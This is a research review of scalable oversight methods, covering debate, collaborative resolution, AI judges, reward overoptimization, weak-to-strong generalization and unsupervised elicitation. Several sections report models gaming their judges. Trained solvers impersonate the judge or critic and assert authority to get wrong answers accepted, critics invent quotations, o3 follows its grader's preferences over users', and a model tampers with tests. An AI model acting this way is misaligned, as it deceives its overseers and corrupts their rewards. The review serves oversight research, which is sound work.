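If weak judges cannot decide between two arguments, the stronger models could try to resolve their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, selected because two models had answered them differently and one of them was right.

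In each turn, each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when the models agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads it and answers the question. In the standard debate used for comparison, each model has to defend its first answer throughout.

| Method | Average accuracy |
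|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Weak judge after two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

On average, the debates gave these judges no useful information about which side was right. The judges scored almost 30 points higher with debate than alone, but debate also reduced their options to two, one of which was always right, so picking a debater by tossing a coin would have scored 50%.

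Collaborative resolution did better. When the two models agreed, the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether they had agreed on the right answer rather than on how well it evaluated answers. Simply accepting the stronger model's answer would have worked slightly better.

Collaboration's advantage over debate depended heavily on the models. Collaboration beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, collaboration also did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments (56.5% against 59.3%). GPT-4o readily abandoned right answers as well as wrong ones.

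Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. That is a large assumption for an oversight method, because a deceptive model could persuade the other model to accept a false answer, and the judge would almost certainly approve it. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. But a debater must at least keep objecting, and a competent judge can check those objections.

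### Which gap each experiment simulates

A judge may lack information that the debater has, reason less well than the debater, or lack the expertise to understand the subject. The table shows which of these disadvantages each study simulated. The studies used different baselines, so the changes in the last column are not directly comparable.

| Study | Judges | Debaters | What the judge lacked | Baseline | Result |
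|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Information: a hidden story | Consultancy | More accurate |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI models | AI models | Information: a hidden story | Judge alone | More accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | Four AI models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Information: a hidden article | Judge alone | More accurate, except the weakest judge |
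| Kenton and colleagues, same text | Four AI models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ability; nothing hidden | Judge alone | Small gain for one judge, losses for the weakest and strongest |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | GPT-4o | Expertise, and the debaters' sources | Judge's first answer | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | Expertise; no hidden text | Judge's first answer | 41.3% to 57.6% |
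| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | AI models, no planted beliefs | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ability; no hidden text | Judge's first answer | From 24.8 points lower to 5.6 higher |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Stronger related models | Ability; nothing hidden | Proposer with no critic | 0.6 to 10.9 points higher |
| Jiang and colleagues, collaboration | Small AI models | Pairs of larger models | Ability; nothing hidden | Standard debate | 49.2% to 62.1% |

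Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing experiments on debate do not generalise to other methods of oversight, and they propose a common way to compare the methods.

### Do weak judges gain the most or the least?

Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not help their weakest judge, and Elasky and colleagues found much the same. Jiang and colleagues report that their method helped the weakest judges most, but this is consistent with the other two results because they were measuring the advantage of collaboration over debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with collaboration than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. In all three studies, the weakest judges were bad at choosing between two arguments, which collaboration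 did not require them to do.

It is harder to explain why people gained from debates that made some small models less accurate, since people were presumably even further behind the debaters. One explanation is that "weak" can mean two things: not knowing the answer, and not being able to tell which argument is better. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of two-option questions and guesses the rest. On the questions it doesn't know, a debate lets it pick the right side with probability s. Debate then raises its accuracy by

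(1 − k) × (s − 0.5)

A reader who has never seen the story but can follow an argument might have k = 0 and s = 0.8, for a gain of 30 points. A strong model that can answer 80% of the questions without the debate (k = 0.8) gains only 8 points, even if s is 0.9. A small model that cannot tell a good argument from a bad one has s = 0.5 and gains nothing, whatever its k. Debate should therefore help most when the judge cannot answer the question alone but is good at evaluating arguments.

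The formula leaves out the harm that debate can do. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell by almost 25 points, which means that debate led it to abandon many answers it had previously got right. Carro and colleagues propose that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. This explanation is tentative, because they did not vary the gap directly and people differ from small models in many other ways.

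Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using debate to produce rewards, developers measure whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first measurement needs questions with known answers, which are scarce in open-ended work such as planning research.

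## Does an AI judge stay accurate when a model is trained to win its approval?

An AI judge often becomes less accurate, sometimes much less, when a model is trained to win its approval. The judge itself doesn't change, but the model learns to write the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this, but they had to limit how much the critic could write.

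### Training finds the judge's errors

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers from models that were not trained to win its approval. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of ordinary wrong answers, but only 10% of wrong answers that contain the phrase "as verified above". If one in 100 wrong answers in the test contains the phrase, the judge still rejects about 94% of them overall, so the weakness is easy to miss. During training, the judge is more likely to approve wrong answers that contain the phrase, so the model learns to use it more often. Once every wrong answer contains it, the judge rejects only 10% of them.

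A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate it will stay when a model is trained to win its approval. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compared ways of predicting which loopholes a model would learn to exploit, using 24 training runs in which an AI judge supplied the only reward. One predictor, called exposure, combines how often the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer with how often the model already writes that kind. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance, exposure scored 0.595 higher than the judge's ordinary accuracy, so accuracy scored at most 0.405, which is worse than chance.

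A flaw in the judge does no harm if the model never produces an answer that triggers it. In one training run against a judge with a known weakness, the model wrote that kind of answer only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and did not learn to exploit the weakness.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says that a Go model trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving was once a fairly strong amateur himself, and he got worse when he played too many games against much weaker people. Programs such as AlphaZero avoid the problem by playing against copies of themselves, so the opponent improves too. Debate training applies the same idea to the critic, but the judge usually stays fixed.

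### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

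The score from the small reward model kept rising, but the score from the large one peaked and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The large reward model's score then followed this formula:

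R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α reflects the benefit of selecting higher-scoring answers, and β reflects the damage from the small reward model's errors. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

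If α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of 148 answers raises the true score by 1, but keeping the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66. The larger search finds more answers that the small reward model overrates.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data both helped. However, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. In their experiments, the best achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

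√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the largest divergence the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%, and only if K increases to match. If K increases faster than log M, the developer risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

### Adding a critic to a weak judge

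These studies used reward models that return only a number. A language model acting as a judge can work through an answer before scoring it, which might make it harder to fool.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a judge by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was overseeing a stronger model. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

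In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The model's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic attacks the solution before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. It can reason privately in either role, but the judge sees only the finished text. The critic loses reward if it exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

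For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with a verifiable reward based on the answer key. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Taking the judge alone as the baseline and the answer key as the ceiling gives

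PGR = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7, or about 45%.

The critic therefore recovered nearly half of the accuracy that the model lost when a judge replaced the answer key. That share is large partly because the loss was only 4.7 points. The answer-key result also comes from a single training run, while the judge alone had three runs and debate had four. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

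### Why stability matters more than two points

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The model had learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments it added to its solutions. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. The model also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

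The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the correct ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance. The score fell steadily in the baseline. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point gain. The baseline's 72.6% was its peak, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answer key. Without one, a developer would see the reward still rising, have no obvious reason to stop, and possibly end up with a much worse model. With the critic, training for too long did little harm.

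Training with a critic was more stable, but it took longer to reach its peak because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the model to write solutions.

Two simpler changes made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

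When the researchers trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. This may be because a trick like impersonating the judge can work on every problem, while the mathematics needed differs each time. A few exploitable problems could therefore teach a model a habit that affects all its answers.

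A second judge might not catch the first judge's mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which a judge approved more and more of a model's answers to school mathematics problems while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families made the same mistakes.

### What critics learn to do

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Right and wrong solutions then earn almost the same reward, which weakens the training signal. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their own 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

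The critic did not become honest even with the limit. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward. Some of its objections identified steps the solution had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The critic behaved the same way when it was openly instructed to argue against the solution.

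Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solution's author had misread the problem, and it easily persuaded the judge. Letting the author reply raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic, though a reply did not help the normal judge. This is some of the better evidence that later rounds of debate can help, since extra rounds made little difference in the earlier experiments without training.

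A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they improved only slowly when their reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a good critic is not enough if the judge does not check the critic's claims. Improvement may have been slow because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or because the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

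### Why other experiments found different results

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to persuade a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a single consultant did not raise it. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant mostly repeated itself.

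Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after a debate and 75% after reading two arguments written independently. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead a model to choose better answers.

Wells and colleagues (2026) studied the same question at about the same time as Google DeepMind, and also trained a model and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but the judge became less accurate because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

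A model can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a correct solution still gets more reward on average, so training favours correct solutions. The DeepMind baseline had a more damaging problem, because the model was learning to get wrong answers accepted.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems and a judge that could already grade them. Wells and colleagues had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's weights.

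Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules of their debate, which rewarded the critic for every rejection and let it speak last. DeepMind's main experiment had both rules too, so they cannot be the whole explanation. DeepMind's strict word limit may have mattered more, because without it DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether it did.

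Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) questioned whether the critic needs training. They imitated training by selecting from the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers could favour the solutions that the judge scored highest, the criticisms that lowered those scores most, or both.

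On programming questions, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary criticism to each solution fixed this. Also selecting the strongest criticisms made almost no further difference on programming questions, puzzles or formal proofs.

That appears to conflict with DeepMind's early experiments, in which critics that did not learn along with the model gave results no better than the judge alone. The difference may come from how each team optimized answers for the judge's approval. Arcadia Alignment selected the best answers to each question separately, so a trick that worked on one question was not carried over to the next. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to reuse a trick across questions, and a critic that never changes may keep missing it.

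The Arcadia researchers list this as a limitation. They also say their questions may have been too easy, or the selection too weak, for a better critic to matter. They used only 28 questions in their main analysis, and the measurements became noisier as they selected more strongly, so they could have missed a small benefit.

### Following the grader

The tricks in DeepMind's baseline exploited one judge. A model could also learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. In the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a version from late in training kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, which suggests that training can strengthen this habit.

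The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents saying that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If each copy uses the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over users'. The researchers trained other pairs of copies on documents in which the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

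Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of o3 from a single training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against all three alternatives. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically rather than to authority in general.

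Learning to cheat also made models respond more strongly to what the documents said about the grader. Changing those statements shifted one coding habit by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to tamper with its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was smaller, from 2 points to 15.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary for OpenAI's blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a late version of o3 that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. They warn that when a grader is imperfect, such a model may pursue "what looks correct over what is correct".

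The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was less clear on two of the four main sets of tasks. But it adds a possibility to the argument that training leads a capable model to give an average person's answers. The model may instead vary its answers to suit its grader. It could give a cardiologist's answer when it predicts that a cardiologist will grade it and a popular misconception when it predicts that the public will. Good results on a test marked by experts would then be weak evidence of the answers the model gives everyone else.

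In the DeepMind baseline, the model learned to impersonate its judge rather than to repeat popular mistakes about mathematics. No ordinary person would do that when solving a problem, so a model trained on an AI judge's approval may give poor answers that resemble neither an expert's nor an average person's.

### Tasks without an answer key

The recent debate-training experiments used mathematics, and Arcadia used programming, puzzles and formal proofs. All of these have known answers, so the researchers could tell that a judge was failing. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and difficult value judgments as tasks that most need an AI judge, and these have no known answers to check against.

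Debate could work worse on such tasks. A judge can sometimes settle a mathematical dispute by redoing the calculation, but it may have no comparable way to tell a sound policy argument from a merely persuasive one.

But mathematics may have made the judge's job harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. So even after the critic found a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. A critic could be more useful on a task where one serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

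A developer would also find it harder to set up the debate. They could easily notice a critic that wins almost every time, as DeepMind's did before the word limit. But if the two sides win about equally often, the developer still needs to know some of the correct answers to check whether the judge is rewarding the right ones.

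## Can a strong model learn the right answers from a weaker teacher's labels?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than its teacher, but rarely as accurate as it would have been if trained on correct labels. Debate, critics and recursive oversight are designed to improve the judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong supervision leaves the teacher's labels flawed and relies on what the student learned in pretraining to compensate for the errors.

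Suppose a model was pretrained on enough medical journals to tell dangerous drug combinations from safe ones. A teacher that labels 70% of combinations correctly can't teach the model the right answers for the other 30%. But the teacher's labels may be enough to show the model that its task is to identify dangerous combinations, which it can then do using what it learned from the journals.

### OpenAI's experiments

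Burns and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in 2023. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Each experiment had four steps:

1. They split a set of questions with known answers in half and trained a small model, the teacher, on the correct answers to the first half.
2. The teacher labelled the second half and made some mistakes.
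3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and its accuracy served as the ceiling.

PGR is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

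| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training models of intermediate size, each on the previous one's labels |
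| Predicting which reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies themselves, without labels |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. On chess, however, training on labels from very weak teachers made some students worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

The result for reward models is the most worrying, because developers use them to train chat assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further techniques. They measured only how often the reward model picked the preferred reply. They didn't train another model to maximize the reward model's scores, and doing so might have exposed more errors.

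### Letting the student disagree

Students learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary training, the student's target is the teacher's label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own verdict:

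target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict

The teacher's label is a probability, while the program rounds the student's prediction to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student's estimate towards 20%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, so the student's estimate stays high.

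If the student is wrong, the same calculation preserves its mistake. The method should therefore help when the student is right in most disagreements with the teacher, and the results fit this. The method slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students, but with the smallest teacher and the largest student it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The rounding also used the fact that the researchers had balanced the datasets so that about half the answers were correct. The program set the cut-off so that half of the student's verdicts in each batch were rounded to 1. Confidence losses gave poor results on very unbalanced data.

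### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 claims about medicines as true or false and gets 200 wrong.

If the 200 mistakes fall at random, about 80% of the labels are right in any group of similar claims. No simple rule predicts which labels are wrong, so the student can copy the mistakes only by memorising them one by one. The simplest pattern that fits most of the labels is the one that gives the right answers. A student that already represents that pattern could approach 100% accuracy.

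Now suppose the teacher mislabels all 200 claims about herbal remedies and labels the other 800 claims correctly. The true answers still match 800 labels, but the rule "give the true answer, except about herbal remedies" matches all 1,000. Training favours that rule, so the student ends up 80% accurate, the same as its teacher. If half the mistakes were random and half were about herbal remedies, the student could reach 90%, for a PGR of 50%.

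Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with science questions. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When they built a teacher from a subset of the student's own internal features, which made it easy for the student to copy, the student barely improved on it. They then added random errors to that teacher's labels, and the student recovered roughly the teacher's earlier accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

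In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to reproduce, which would have helped the students here. A human teacher's errors might be easier to reproduce.

### A condition for correcting the teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves conditions under which a student corrects its teacher's mistakes. The result depends on neighbours, which are examples the student should treat alike, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. Suppose the teacher mislabels an example but labels many of its neighbours correctly. A student that answers neighbours alike can copy the mistake only by getting those neighbours wrong too, so copying it makes the student fit the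 teacher's labels worse overall.

For a student that always answers neighbours alike, the bound is

student's error ≤ D + e(1 − 1.5c)

Here e is the teacher's error rate, D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and c measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. The theorem holds only if the teacher is right more than half the time on each class and D is not too large. An extra term weakens the bound for students that sometimes give neighbours different answers.

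Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 20%. If c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 16%, so it must have improved on its teacher. If c is 0.5, the bound is 25%, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

The paper tests the theory on film reviews. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and leaves the review unlabeled if the counts are equal. The student is a simple classifier that uses a pretrained model's representation of the text.

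| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected its teacher where the connection was strong but did slightly worse than its teacher where the connection was weak. It also did better than guessing on reviews the teacher had not labelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. A student that only counted words could have fitted the teacher's rule perfectly and learned nothing more, so the pretrained representation matters as much as the labels.

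Measuring c requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so a developer without the answers could not easily use the theorem to predict whether the strong model will succeed. The theorem could still help the developer understand a success after it happens.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves that under certain assumptions a student beats its teacher by at least as much as they disagree. It also finds that a poor teacher limits the student, and that training too long on the teacher's labels makes the student copy them.

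### Why human teachers might be harder to surpass

OpenAI's student models may have had an unfair advantage, because their pretraining data contained a lot of text by people who could do the tasks. Some of the science questions had probably appeared online in a similar form, with answers. A superhuman model's best knowledge might be things it learned for itself that no one had written down, and a weaker teacher's labels might not bring out that knowledge as easily.

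Burns and colleagues tested this with image models trained on unlabelled pictures. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. So a student can surpass its teacher on a task without having seen the correct answers. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so this result doesn't show whether the method would work for knowledge that no person has.

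A second objection is that a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people believe, including their mistakes. The student models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small model's answers.

Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher's mistakes are trivial to copy by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to under 5%, though results varied widely between tasks. This is an extreme case, since a real student would have to infer its teacher's verdicts, but it shows that the good results depended on the mistakes being hard to copy. The researchers suggested a more realistic test, in which young schoolchildren label data for the strongest available models.

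A student might also recognise that a label is wrong but reproduce it because training rewards matching the label. Burns and colleagues assume, without testing it, that pretrained models don't yet have long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. This assumption is harder to defend for models already trained with reinforcement learning, which made o3 more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. Starting from a model that has only been pretrained, as OpenAI did, partly addresses this problem.

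### Using debate to improve the labels

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined the two approaches by giving the weak teacher a debate to read. For each question, two copies of the strong model argued over whether a proposed answer was correct. The researchers trained four copies of the weak model on correct answers, each with a different set of debates, and averaged their predictions to label new questions. The strong model then learned from those labels.

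The teachers had 7 billion parameters and the student had 14 billion. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ and CosmosQA test reading comprehension, and the task in AnthropicHH is to identify which of two replies people preferred.

| Task | Teacher alone | Student, ordinary labels | Student, labels made with debate | Ceiling | PGR without and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44%, 76% |
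| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51%, 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30%, 57% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35%, 70% |

The gains in PGR look large because the gaps are tiny. On SciQ, debate raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. On AnthropicHH, even the ceiling is close to chance, so recovering 70% of the gap means very little.

Much of the gain came from using four teachers. With a single teacher that had read one debate per question, PGR was 50% on SciQ and 39% on CosmosQA. Four teachers that had read the same debate did little better than one, so the variety of arguments seems to have mattered. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the debaters losing track of long transcripts.

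The confidence loss, which had worked so well at OpenAI, gave no consistent benefit here. At OpenAI it helped most when the student was far more capable than the teacher, but these two models differed in size by only a factor of two.

### Doing without a teacher

If a teacher's labels mainly remind the student of what it already knows, the student might not need them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

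score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from the others. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both hold, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. Without the contradiction term, the method could give every example the same label, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

The search begins with about eight random labels. The program picks an example, has the model label it given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

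Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.0% with ICM labels and 78.1% with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, it was 90.9% with ICM labels and 92.0% with correct labels. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it was 68.0% with ICM labels and 65.5% with labels from individual people.

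The TruthfulQA result is relevant to whether a pretrained model distinguishes what is true from what people say. The model's most coherent labels mostly did not mark popular myths as true, as they might have if it had learned only which statements are popular. However, the researchers could not check whether the test and its answers were in the pretraining data.

ICM was also tested on guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, a task at which models are much better than people. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels, while the annotators' labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

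In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model, then used that reward model to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 as a chat assistant. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so the comparison depends on an AI judge.

ICM can only find concepts the model already has. When the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. People would still have to state what they want and check that the model has understood it.

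### When coherent labels are about something else

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherent labels can be accurate. A pretrained model can describe a set of labels briefly if it assigns them a high joint probability, and preferring brief descriptions guards against overfitting. But labels can also be coherent for reasons other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), from Google DeepMind, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency test used by an earlier method, and found that such methods seem to pick up the most prominent feature.

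*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in a wider range of methods, including some that learn from labels on easy questions and one that is similar to ICM but needs less compute. The prompt asked whether politicians' statements and other political claims were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

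The data can also be lopsided. A company looking for malicious computer commands, for example, will mostly have harmless ones to learn from. Unsupervised methods were already poor at this task when half the examples were malicious, partly because they learned features such as length. They often became worse when 99% or all of the examples were harmless.

Finally, some questions have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, about which a good method should be unsure. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. The method related to ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

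Combining several methods or adding labelled easy questions sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or weak-to-strong training, so those two methods may fail in the same ways less often. In an accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

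### Handing the problem to AI agents

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic were using AI agents to look for better ways to train a student on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap.

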